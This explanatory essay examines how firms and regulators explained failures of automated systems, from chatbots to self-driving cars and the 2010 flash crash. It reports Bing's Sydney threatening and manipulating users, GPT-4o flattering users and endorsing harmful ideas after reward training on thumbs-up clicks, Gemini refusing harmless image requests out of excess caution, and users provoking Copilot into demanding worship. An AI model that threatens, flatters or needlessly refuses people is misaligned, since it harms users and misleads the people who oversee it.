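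In *The new Bing & Edge*, a blog post about the first week of testing, Microsoft said that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or users could provoke it into replies outside "our designed tone". It suggested that a very long session could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes reflected the user's tone. Microsoft added that this took a lot of prompting, so most people would never see it, and reported that users had given 71% of the AI-powered answers a thumbs-up.

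In line with its diagnosis, Microsoft capped conversations, soon settling on six turns, and let users choose between a more precise and a more creative tone. It said from the start that it meant to raise the cap. By September 2023 the limit was 30 turns, and Search Engine Roundtable quoted Mikhail Parakhin, a Microsoft executive, as saying that nobody got that far. Parakhin wrote that the limit was by then mostly a way to slow down bots and remind people to start a new conversation.

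Conversation length cannot have been the whole cause, because von Hagen received threats after only a few questions. A cap on length also leaves the model unchanged and removes only the circumstances in which a behaviour appears, much as a pharmacy could stop its chatbot from answering questions about blood thinners. Similar but milder behaviour returned in February 2024, when users got the same chatbot, by then renamed Copilot, to call itself SupremacyAGI and demand their worship. Microsoft called this an exploit, which attributed the behaviour to users, as it had with Tay.

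Much of the coverage treated Sydney as a curiosity. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits long conversations with Bing's ChatGPT mode can send it haywire* called the company's wording "very diplomatic" for a chatbot that had behaved so erratically. TweakTown's *Microsoft tells us why its Bing chatbot went off the rails* added an "(ahem)" to Microsoft's remark that people were using Bing for "social entertainment". This light tone was reasonable. Sydney could only produce text, its targets were mostly journalists and enthusiasts who had tried to provoke it, and they could ignore what it told them, even when it urged one to leave his wife. Microsoft had also offered a mundane explanation and a quick fix.

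Some AI safety researchers were concerned less about the harm Bing Chat had done than about the kind of failure it showed. Evan Hubinger, who works on preventing misalignment, wrote a post on the forum LessWrong titled "Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned". Researchers had argued for years that developers might be unable to control what their systems aim at, and Bing Chat threatened and manipulated people when its makers wanted a polite search assistant. Two of the richest organisations in the field had worked on it. It could also search the web, so it could find what von Hagen had written about it and respond with hostility, which made the threats look less like random text.

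Microsoft's *RAI for the new Bing April 2023* (2023) unintentionally lends some support to the view that chatbot failures warn of wider risk. Microsoft wrote that it had used state-of-the-art methods to find and reduce potential harms before release. If so, the best methods available had failed to prevent behaviour that ordinary users found within a week, and other companies using the same methods should expect similar failures.

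But the evidence for a wider problem with AI was weaker than the transcripts suggested. Language models are trained on a great deal of fiction about rogue computers, and Roose had asked Sydney about its "shadow self", so a dark monologue was a likely continuation whatever the model's aims, if it had any. ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released less than three months earlier, rarely behaved this way. Hubinger himself noted this difference and was surprised at how bad Sydney's fine-tuning (the later training that shapes a model's manner) appeared to be. His title suggests a general problem with AI, but that observation supports the explanation that Microsoft and OpenAI had done a poor job on one product. Sydney showed that developers could lose control of a chatbot's character, but not how often they would or that the problem would grow with more capable models.

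The alarming interpretation was still around in November 2024, when the programmer Simon Willison and Benj Edwards of *Ars Technica* held a public discussion called "Bing Chat: Our First Encounter with Manipulative AI".

### Gemini's images and the same mistake at Adobe

In February 2024, Google's Gemini app drew black versions of America's Founding Fathers, a female pope and a dark-skinned Nazi soldier, and often refused requests for pictures of white people. Google then stopped the app from making any images of people.

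Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice-president at Google, explained the failure in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, since a user who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to be of one ethnicity. But it had not allowed for requests where a range makes no sense. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and treated harmless prompts as sensitive. In Stone's terms, this is inadvertent harm, the unintended result of a well-meant action.

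Raghavan described the Gemini app as "a specific product" separate from Search, from Google's other products and from its underlying models, and recommended Search for reliable information on current events. Yet he also wrote that hallucinations, meaning confident falsehoods, were a known problem with all large language models. Confining the fault to one product could protect Google's other products, while attributing it to the whole technology could deflect blame from Google. A systemic explanation is not always the harshest one for a company, because a problem shared by every developer is hard to attribute to one company's negligence.

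Four days later Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, gave staff a third explanation. According to Michigan Public's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"* (2024), Pichai called the responses "completely unacceptable" and promised structural changes, better launch processes, and more evaluation and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. This comes close to treating the failure as a problem with how the company works, because changes this broad go well beyond correcting one bad setting.

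The technology analyst Ben Thompson argued that Google's culture had put an extreme left-wing view into its AI and that Gemini's images were no accident. Reed Albergotti (2024), in *Adobe Firefly repeats the same AI blunders as Google Gemini*, tested that idea by trying similar prompts on Firefly. Adobe had trained Firefly on very different images, and Albergotti considered Adobe a more traditional company with little of Google's employee activism. Firefly still drew black soldiers fighting for Nazi Germany, black Founding Fathers and black Vikings. Adobe's customers had complained about the problem in May 2023, nine months before the Gemini scandal, but few people had noticed.

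Albergotti's test is the kind of evidence needed for a claim about a whole class of systems, and it counts against the view that Google's culture was the sole cause. He concluded that the problem was inherent in the architecture of generative AI. The test supports the narrower claim that developers had training data in which white people were overrepresented and corrected for it by steering the output towards variety, but their models could not reliably detect when variety was wrong. Brookings' *Rendering misrepresentation* reports that Meta's image generator also drew racially diverse Founding Fathers, and that such techniques had sometimes backfired. A critic could still argue that the whole industry shares Google's politics, and a comparison among technology companies can't rule that out.

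The OECD's *Adobe Firefly AI Generates Historically Inaccurate and Racially Misleading Images* (2024), an entry in its news monitor, classed the Firefly case as an incident and described the Gemini episode as part of a pattern. Adobe explained that Firefly "isn't meant for generating photorealistic depictions of real or historical events", which placed part of the responsibility on users who requested such images.

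Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people for six months. *New in Gemini*, published by Google in August 2024, announced that the feature would gradually return for paying users, along with a new image model, Imagen 3, and unspecified technical improvements. Replacing the model was a bigger repair than Google's earlier explanation, "our tuning", had suggested. Choosing whom to draw by default remained difficult. In December 2025 *The Guardian* reported that a later Google model, Nano Banana Pro, answered repeated requests for a volunteer helping children in Africa almost entirely with images of white women surrounded by black children.

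### Grok and the changes xAI blamed

Elon Musk's company xAI runs Grok, a chatbot that answers posts on the social network X. In May 2025, Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects. In a statement that IT-Online reprinted, xAI said that on 14 May somebody had made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, the hidden instructions a chatbot receives before the user's message. The company said the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and broke company policy.

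xAI blamed an unnamed employee for deliberately changing Grok's prompt without authorization, which led the chatbot to bring up "white genocide" in conversations. According to *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing "white genocide" into conversations*, the company disclosed neither who had changed the prompt nor how. Its explanation is plausible, because an odd instruction would account for Grok raising the same topic everywhere. But the public could not tell whether the employee had acted alone or followed a manager's wishes, and Musk himself had often made similar claims about South Africa. According to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, he had also advertised Grok as the most "based" chatbot, slang for unafraid to offend.

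xAI's promised fixes went further than its explanation. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, the company said it would publish its system prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. By adding the new rule on reviews, xAI partly admitted that its existing review process was inadequate, since whoever made the change had got around it. xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that Grok questioned the Holocaust death toll in the same period as the May change, and that xAI did not clearly say whether that change was responsible.

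The next failure came less than two months later. On 7 July xAI updated some code, and for 16 hours Grok posted antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler". The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports that xAI apologised and called it an isolated incident. Outdated instructions had come back into use and led Grok to mirror the tone of posts on X, including extremist ones. xAI said that the underlying language model did not cause the failure. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* adds that xAI removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new prompt.

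xAI blamed instructions that it could quickly delete, but Musk, its owner, contradicted this on the day of the apology. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI Apologizes for Grok's Antisemitic Rants That Praised Hitler* reproduces a post in which Musk says he had spent hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". He wrote that the next foundation model should be much better. His explanation placed the fault in the training data, which xAI could fix only by building another model.

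Both may have been partly right. An instruction to match the tone of a post can only bring out what the model is able to produce, and a model trained on less extremist material might have mirrored the same posts more mildly. The official account also resembles Microsoft's 2023 claim that Sydney reflected its users' tone, and the popular account of Tay as repeating what people told it. The causes were not identical, because xAI had instructed Grok to match tone in the July case, while Microsoft reported that Sydney tended to do so without being asked. Still, both companies described a chatbot copying the worst behavior of the people it was responding to, and each treated this as a fault in its own settings.

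By July, it was hard to call xAI's chatbot failures isolated. Even if the company's explanations for the February, May and July failures were all true, together they would still describe a company that could not control changes to its own product. Each new narrow explanation strengthened the view that the problem lay with the company, though how much weight such repetition deserves as evidence is a separate question.

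In late December 2025, X users began replying to photographs of women and asking Grok to undress them, and Grok publicly posted edited pictures of the women in bikinis or underwear. Some of the pictures showed children. Musk wrote in January 2026 that Grok made images only when users asked and refused illegal requests, and that if "adversarial hacking" of its prompts produced something unexpected, the company would fix "the bug" immediately. Microsoft had explained Tay's failure in the same way, as the work of hostile users who exploited a defect.

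Hacking explains the failure less well, because most of these users asked in plain words for a bikini and the feature supplied one. A better explanation is that xAI had built a permissive image editor and let people use it on any photograph on X by posting a reply. X first restricted the feature to paying subscribers, which reduced the number of people who could use it but did not make it refuse any requests. On 14 January, X said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes. Reuters reporters then tried Grok on photographs of themselves and their colleagues, and it still produced sexualised images in most of their tests, even when they told it that the person had not consented.

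Regulators investigated the companies rather than leaving the problem to users and bug fixes. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January, and California's attorney general announced one into xAI two days later. The European Commission followed on 26 January, asking whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks before it deployed Grok's features in the EU. That question concerns decisions the company made before the first picture appeared, so fixing the software later would not resolve it.

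### What OpenAI admitted about sycophancy

Companies appeared to choose the narrowest explanation available for the failures of Tay, Sydney and Grok. OpenAI's account of a failure in April 2025 is the best evidence that companies don't always do this.

On 24 and 25 April OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, encouraged their anger and endorsed impulsive decisions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that when one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations, ChatGPT offered "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger". OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

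In its brief first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that desirable qualities such as being supportive could have unintended side effects, and that no single default personality could suit 500 million weekly users. This made the failure sound partly like a matter of taste, although OpenAI also promised to refine its core training techniques. Willison (2025) called the post "relatively thin" but was delighted with the follow-up, which he compared to a good postmortem of a service outage.

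OpenAI's follow-up, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), appeared on 2 May. It explains that in reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believed that this signal, together with other changes that had each looked beneficial, had weakened the main signal limiting sycophancy. OpenAI called this an early assessment and reported no experiment that removed the changes one by one, so it is uncertain how much the thumbs signal contributed.

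OpenAI then explained that it had released the model because its automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. None of the tests it required before a launch measured sycophancy, even though its staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI favoured the users' response and later wrote that "this was the wrong call". Relying on users' approval to check the model was partly circular, because that approval had helped to train the fault. Microsoft had likewise cited a 71% thumbs-up rate in the week of Sydney's threats.

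An explanation like this makes it hard to see the failure as an isolated bug. OpenAI named a training method, a missing test and a decision by its own managers, and said it would treat problems of behaviour, including deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a launch. Pichai had promised changes of this kind in his memo, but to employees and without the details. OpenAI could have said only that it had released a faulty update and withdrawn it, which would have been accurate but about as informative as xAI's statement in July.

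OpenAI had reasons to be frank. Millions of people had seen the flattery, so a vague answer would have convinced few of them, and the company could readily restore the previous model. Admitting the fault also carried less risk in May 2025 than it would have a few months later, when a family sued the company over a death linked to ChatGPT. Firms generally have a motive to blame software. Srinivasan, in *When Algorithms Fail*, found that consumers react less harshly to a brand when an algorithm made the error than when a person did. According to *When the Algorithm Becomes the Brand Crisis* (2026), a review of such evidence, the research explains people's immediate blame and trust better than lasting damage to a firm's reputation, so it remains uncertain whether candour benefits firms.

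In its post, OpenAI wrote broadly about its own practices, including how it approves updates, but almost nothing about other developers. A reader might not guess that competitors' chatbots were sycophantic too. Any developer that trains a chatbot on users' ratings could expect the same pull towards flattery. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic had already found sycophancy in five leading AI assistants from several companies, and found that the human preferences used in training tended to reward it.

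The rollback removed the worst of the behaviour but did not end it, as one would expect if the April update had only strengthened an existing tendency. In July, after a *New York Times* article about people whose conversations with ChatGPT had sent them "spiraling", Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) compared OpenAI's statements with its actions. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August, it reported cutting the rate of sycophantic replies from 14.5% to under 6% on prompts designed to provoke them. The 14.5% rate was for GPT-4o, more than three months after OpenAI had withdrawn the faulty update.

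## Who was held responsible for deaths involving self-driving cars

After a fatal self-driving car crash, police and federal investigators can measure the road, question witnesses and ask for the car's logs. The public record is therefore much fuller than after a chatbot failure, when outsiders usually have only the company's account of what went wrong. People have still disagreed about who was responsible for the crashes, partly because the investigators have different jobs.

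Two American agencies have done most of the investigating. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicles. It investigates crashes for safety defects in the vehicle and can force a recall if it finds one. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents but cannot order recalls or write rules. It looks for a "probable cause" and for contributing factors, which can include a distracted driver, a badly run company or a lax regulator. It does not assign fault, and the law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages over the accidents they cover.

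### One Tesla crash, two investigations

On 7 May 2016, Joshua Brown was travelling on a highway near Williston, Florida, in a Tesla with Autopilot switched on. Autopilot steers within a lane and adjusts the car's speed to the traffic ahead, but the driver must watch the road throughout. A truck turned left across Brown's path. Neither he nor the car braked, and the car went under the trailer at 74 mph, killing him.

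NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017) closed the agency's Tesla inquiry that January without identifying a defect. Tesla had designed its automatic brakes to prevent rear-end collisions. In track tests, a Tesla and a Mercedes both avoided most rear-end collisions, but neither responded effectively to a vehicle crossing in front. NHTSA surveyed a dozen carmakers, none of which said its automatic brakes were designed to stop for crossing traffic.

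NHTSA was judging whether Tesla's product fell below the standard of the time, so a weakness shared by the whole industry counted in Tesla's favour. For anyone looking for a wider warning, the same survey would be a reason for concern, because other companies' cars could also be expected to miss a crossing truck.

A product can be defective even if it works as designed. NHTSA noted that a danger from misuse may count as a defect if the misuse was reasonably foreseeable, and that manufacturers must design "with the inattentive driver in mind". The truck should have been visible to Brown for at least seven seconds, and NHTSA called a distraction of that length uncommon but foreseeable. The agency ordered Tesla to explain which kinds of Autopilot misuse it had considered, and concluded that the company's safeguards had dealt with any unreasonable risk.

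The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), published that September, found that Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of Brown's trip and had detected his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time. Tesla's manual said to use the system only on highways and limited-access roads, but the car let him turn it on elsewhere. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with Brown's inattention due to overreliance on automation. It listed Autopilot's design as a contributing factor because the design had permitted that overreliance.

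The NTSB also looked beyond Tesla, asking six carmakers with similar systems to limit their use to the conditions they were designed for and to find better ways of checking that drivers were paying attention. Board member Christopher Hart added that the name "Autopilot" might lead ordinary drivers to think they did not need to pay attention at all.

News reports simplified both findings. BuzzFeed News' *Tesla Cleared In Fatal Autopilot Crash Investigation* and The Truth About Cars' *NHTSA's Tesla Autopilot Death Investigation Comes to a Close* (2017) both went further than NHTSA, which had stated that closing the case was not a finding that no defect existed. The latter said NHTSA had cleared Autopilot "of any responsibility". Both articles also repeated NHTSA's figure of a roughly 40% fall in Tesla's crash rate. BuzzFeed News tied the fall to times when Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot,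 was "activated", but the figure covered all miles driven after the software was installed, whether or not it was on. When the NTSB met that September, the headline of Lowy (2017), *Investigators fault driver in Tesla Autopilot crash*, blamed Brown, while the first sentence gave Autopilot's design limitations "a major role". People who read only the headlines could have believed that both agencies had exonerated Tesla.

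In March 2019 another Tesla on Autopilot drove under a semitrailer in Delray Beach, Florida, killing its driver. The NTSB again cited overreliance and a design that permitted it, and this time added Tesla's failure to limit the system to suitable conditions. NHTSA eventually came to a similar view in *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), which describes a review of 956 crashes, of which 467 proved relevant. In 211 of those, a Tesla hit something ahead that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to. NHTSA found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a part. Tesla had by then recalled about two million cars to strengthen Autopilot's warnings, and NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the remedy worked.

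NHTSA took seven years and hundreds of crashes to reach a conclusion close to the one the NTSB had drawn from a single death. The delay was harmful, but the larger sample helped show how often drivers stopped watching the road, not just that the design allowed it.

### What Uber's car perceived

An Uber test car hit Elaine Herzberg at 39 mph as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. She was the first pedestrian known to have died in a collision with a self-driving car. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system, and Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The next day, Tempe's police chief told the *San Francisco Chronicle* that the crash would have been hard to avoid whether a human or a computer was driving, and that Uber was probably not at fault.

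The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) contradicted this. The car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it hit her:

| Seconds before impact | What the system took her for | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | An unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | A vehicle | Standing still |
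| 3.9 | A vehicle | Driving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | A vehicle and an unknown object by turns | Driving along the next lane and standing still by turns |
| 2.6 | A bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | A bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | An unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; the car planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | A bicycle | In the car's path; the system recognised an emergency but held off braking |
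| 0.2 | A bicycle | An alarm sounded as the car began a gradual slowdown |

Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, but the system could not detect this because it discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it changed the object's classification. It therefore treated her as a series of new objects, most of which seemed to be standing still. Uber had also not programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although the company's training for operators covered jaywalkers and operators said they met them routinely.

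Two decisions about braking made the error more dangerous. When Uber's system detected an emergency that required hard braking, it waited one second before acting, to keep false alarms from making the car brake violently. After that second, it would brake hard only if this could prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually, even though braking hard could have made the impact less severe.

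Uber had also arranged for the Volvo's factory emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its braking system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, and the simulation assumed perfect sensors. But an independent British test with a crash dummy also found that a standard Volvo would have avoided the collision or slowed considerably.

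An engineer could treat all of these as specific faults, and Uber did fix them. When it resumed testing in December 2018, its software kept track of an object's earlier positions, allowed for jaywalkers and no longer delayed braking. Uber had also changed its radars' frequency so that Volvo's braking system could stay on. According to Uber's own simulation, the revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

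In the NTSB's view, the safety of testing on public roads depended on safeguards against the software's mistakes. It did not consider the mistakes themselves an adequate explanation for the crash, because everyone expects an experimental system to make them. Uber had turned off one safeguard, Volvo's emergency braking, and removed another, a second employee in the car, which left Vasquez as the only one.

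### The operator, the company and the state

Footage from inside the car showed that Vasquez spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards where she had put her phone, which was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its data showed no interaction at the time. Her lawyers later argued that she had only been listening to the programme and had been looking at a work phone.

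The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start reacting. It named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. It also called prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop checking a machine that rarely fails. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. The NTSB wrote that "humans are very poor at this task", referring to people's general ability to monitor automation for failures.

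Uber had evidence that its operators were struggling to stay attentive. In the 11 months to February 2018, it caught 18 of them breaking its phone rule and dismissed nine. It had cameras pointing at the operators but checked the footage infrequently, usually after someone reported a problem. Its self-driving division had no safety department or dedicated safety manager. About five months before the crash, Uber cut the number of people in each car from two to one, partly to run more cars. The NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment, oversight and measures against complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all of them to an inadequate safety culture.

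Two further contributing factors lay outside the company. Herzberg, who had a high level of methamphetamine in her blood, had crossed where Arizona law prohibited it. Arizona had also supervised testing too little. A company with an operator in the car did not need to apply to the state. Arizona banned Uber's tests after Herzberg's death, but twenty months later it still let other companies test in the same way. The NTSB recommended that Arizona examine every developer's safety plan before granting a permit, and that NHTSA make developers submit safety assessments, which were then voluntary. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, called the crash "predictable and avoidable" and criticised NHTSA for leaving safety to guidance that companies could ignore.

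Yavapai County Attorney Sheila Polk took over the decision on whether to charge Uber because the Maricopa County prosecutor's office had previously worked with the company. In March 2019 she found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber (Yavapai County Attorney, 2019), but she wanted police to investigate Vasquez further (Fortune, 2019). A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to a lesser charge, endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

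### Testing the "moral crumple zone"

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this kind of outcome a "moral crumple zone". *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how people may wrongly hold a human responsible for an automated system over which that human had limited control. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of Elish's examples is the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, for which the pilots received much of the blame. Ice had blocked the aircraft's speed sensors and the autopilot had disconnected, so the pilots suddenly had to fly a plane whose behaviour they misunderstood.

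Vasquez's case fits this description only in part. She had little control over the choices that made her the last safeguard, and the car warned her only a fifth of a second before the impact. But she could have braked at any time, and the NTSB thought she would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe if she had been watching the road. She also knew that Uber prohibited using a phone while driving.

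The idea describes who was punished better than who was found at fault. The NTSB found serious failings by Vasquez, Uber and Arizona, but only Vasquez faced a criminal charge. This may have had more to do with criminal law than with a wish to protect Uber. One person's conduct over a few seconds is easier to prosecute than a series of management decisions by different people, each made for some technical or commercial reason. Uber did not escape entirely. It settled with Herzberg's family, shut down its Arizona operation and, in December 2020, agreed to sell its self-driving division to a competitor, Aurora.

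Experiments suggest that the public might divide blame in a similar way. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people about hypothetical cases in which a car controlled jointly by two "drivers", each either a human or a machine, killed a pedestrian. When only one driver made an error, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was the human or the machine. When a human and a machine both made errors, participants blamed the machine less. Awad and colleagues warned that the public might therefore underreact to faulty automation, and that relying on juries rather than national rules to set safety standards could fail.

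People may be less forgiving of a machine that has no human partner. *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) found that people blamed automated vehicles more than human drivers for mistakes in the same situations, even when the situation was harder for the automated vehicle. The two studies suggest that a human supervisor can draw blame away from a machine. But participants in both studies judged short written cases, without the months of evidence that a court or an investigator would see.

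### A jury divides the blame

In April 2019 George McGee was using Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and reached for it. His Tesla ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the vehicle, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Tesla argued that McGee alone was responsible because he had overridden the car's speed control by pressing the accelerator. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and had exaggerated what it could do. The NTSB had raised the first of these problems two years before the Key Largo crash, after Brown's death.

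In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. A jury can divide responsibility like this, whereas a defect inquiry has to decide whether a product needs a recall. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said after the verdict that it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

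The 67–33 split matches the pattern in Awad and colleagues' experiments, but the punitive damages are hard to call an underreaction. Jurors may blame the driver more and still want to punish the company, though one verdict doesn't show whether most juries would.

### What Cruise left out

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran taxis without drivers, so it had no operator to share the blame. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

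At first the crash looked like an accident that someone else had caused. Cruise told journalists about the human driver and the initial impact but not about the dragging, which its staff learned of within a day. It also showed regulators video of the crash. Later, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that Cruise employees had meant to let the video "speak for itself", but that connection problems had probably kept some officials from seeing all of it, and nobody had pointed out the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that Cruise had not disclosed the dragging. On 24 October the department suspended the company's driverless permits because it considered the cars unsafe and because Cruise had misrepresented their safety.

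The consequences of one car's manoeuvre soon spread across Cruise. The company stopped its driverless operations across the country, recalled 950 cars to change how they responded after a collision, lost its chief executive and cut about a quarter of its staff. In 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over incomplete crash reports. It also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. That December General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi work, citing the time and money it would take to expand in a competitive market.

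Cruise could have fixed its software by changing when a car pulls over after a crash. But once officials believed the company had concealed part of what happened, they had reason to doubt its account of every other incident, and a software update could not remove that doubt. Uber's failings had been at least as serious and someone had died, but Uber gave the NTSB detailed data and was soon testing again on a small scale. The cases also differed in other ways, including the regulators involved and how many driverless cars were already on the road, so disclosure can explain only part of why the two companies fared differently.

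### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, tried to fix a problem with how its cars responded to stopped school buses, but the problem recurred. American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. NHTSA opened an inquiry in October 2025 after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around such a bus. The school district in Austin, Texas, then reported 19 violations by Waymo cars since the start of the school year, none of which had injured a child.

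Waymo updated its software in November and filed a recall of about 3,000 cars in December. A "recall" of driverless cars can simply mean a software update, which the company may already have installed. But the Austin district said that at least five of the 19 violations occurred after Waymo told it about earlier updates, and the district recorded more after the recall. In January 2026 the NTSB began its own investigation, so both agencies were again examining the same failure.

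Waymo's cars run the same software, so when one illegally passes a stopped school bus, there is reason to expect violations across the fleet, whereas one human driver's violation is little evidence about other drivers. The Austin reports confirmed that expectation. Violations that continue after a fix also suggest that the company had not fully understood the cause. Waymo's violations are much weaker evidence about other companies' cars, which run different software and would need their own tests around school buses.

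### What happened to public trust in 2018

Five days after Herzberg's death, a Tesla driver, Walter Huang, died in a crash in California while using Autopilot. In late 2017, the American Automobile Association (AAA), a motoring organisation, asked drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car, and 63% said yes. In April 2018, a few weeks after the two deaths, 73% said yes. AAA surveyed about 1,000 adults each time, so sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the rise.

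The deaths could plausibly have caused the rise in fear, but a comparison of before and after can't show that they did. Everyone in the country could have heard about the crashes, so there was no similar group who hadn't to compare them with, and other news about self-driving cars could have changed opinion in the same months. The 2018 figure may also partly have been a return to the usual level. The share of people who were afraid had fallen from 78% in early 2017 to 63% by the end of that year, a larger change than the rise that followed. By early 2019 it was 71%, still close to where it had been after the deaths. Because AAA asked about self-driving cars in general, a driver who had lost confidence only in Uber could have given the same answer as one who now distrusted the whole technology.

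## How regulators responded to automated trading crashes

On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. Unlike investigators of a self-driving car crash, financial regulators had no single machine to examine first. Thousands of people and programs had been trading that afternoon, and most of the programs seemed to have worked as their owners intended. Two years later, the broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes because of a fault in its own software. Regulators responded to the 2010 crash mostly with rules for the whole market, and to Knight's losses with a penalty for the firm.

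### Thirty-six minutes in May 2010

The official account of the 2010 "flash crash" comes from the staffs of two American agencies, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates shares. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* collects the findings they released that September.

The crash began in E-mini futures, contracts that investors use to bet on the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, or to protect themselves against its movements. At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a mutual-fund company set out to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. Bad economic news from Europe had already made investors nervous, and buyers were becoming scarce.

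The company left the sale to a program. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the agencies' description of the program, which aimed to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, "without regard to price or time". If 10,000 contracts had traded in the last minute, it would try to sell 900 in the next. If volume doubled, it would try to sell 1,800, even while the price was collapsing. The sale took about 20 minutes, while an earlier one of the same size had taken the company more than five hours.

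High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and avoid holding much for long, bought many of the first contracts. At about 2:41 they began selling them. Few other buyers were left, so they traded largely with one another. In 14 seconds near the low point they traded more than 27,000 contracts, while their combined holdings grew by only about 200. Almost nobody new was buying, but the fund's program measured only volume, so this trading made it sell faster.

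By 2:45:28 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and buyers' outstanding orders had shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of their level that morning. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Traders could still submit and cancel orders during the pause. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

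The fall had also spread to shares. Some traders bought the cheap futures and sold shares in the same 500 companies, which is normally a safe way to profit from a price gap between two markets. Other firms' systems paused automatically when prices moved too far, and many firms stopped buying. The five-second halt did not apply to shares, and some kept falling after the futures had started to recover. *The Flash Crash* by Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), a different paper with the same title, gives the example of the consulting company Accenture, whose shares fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49 and were back at $39.51 by 2:50. Apple briefly traded at almost $100,000 a share.

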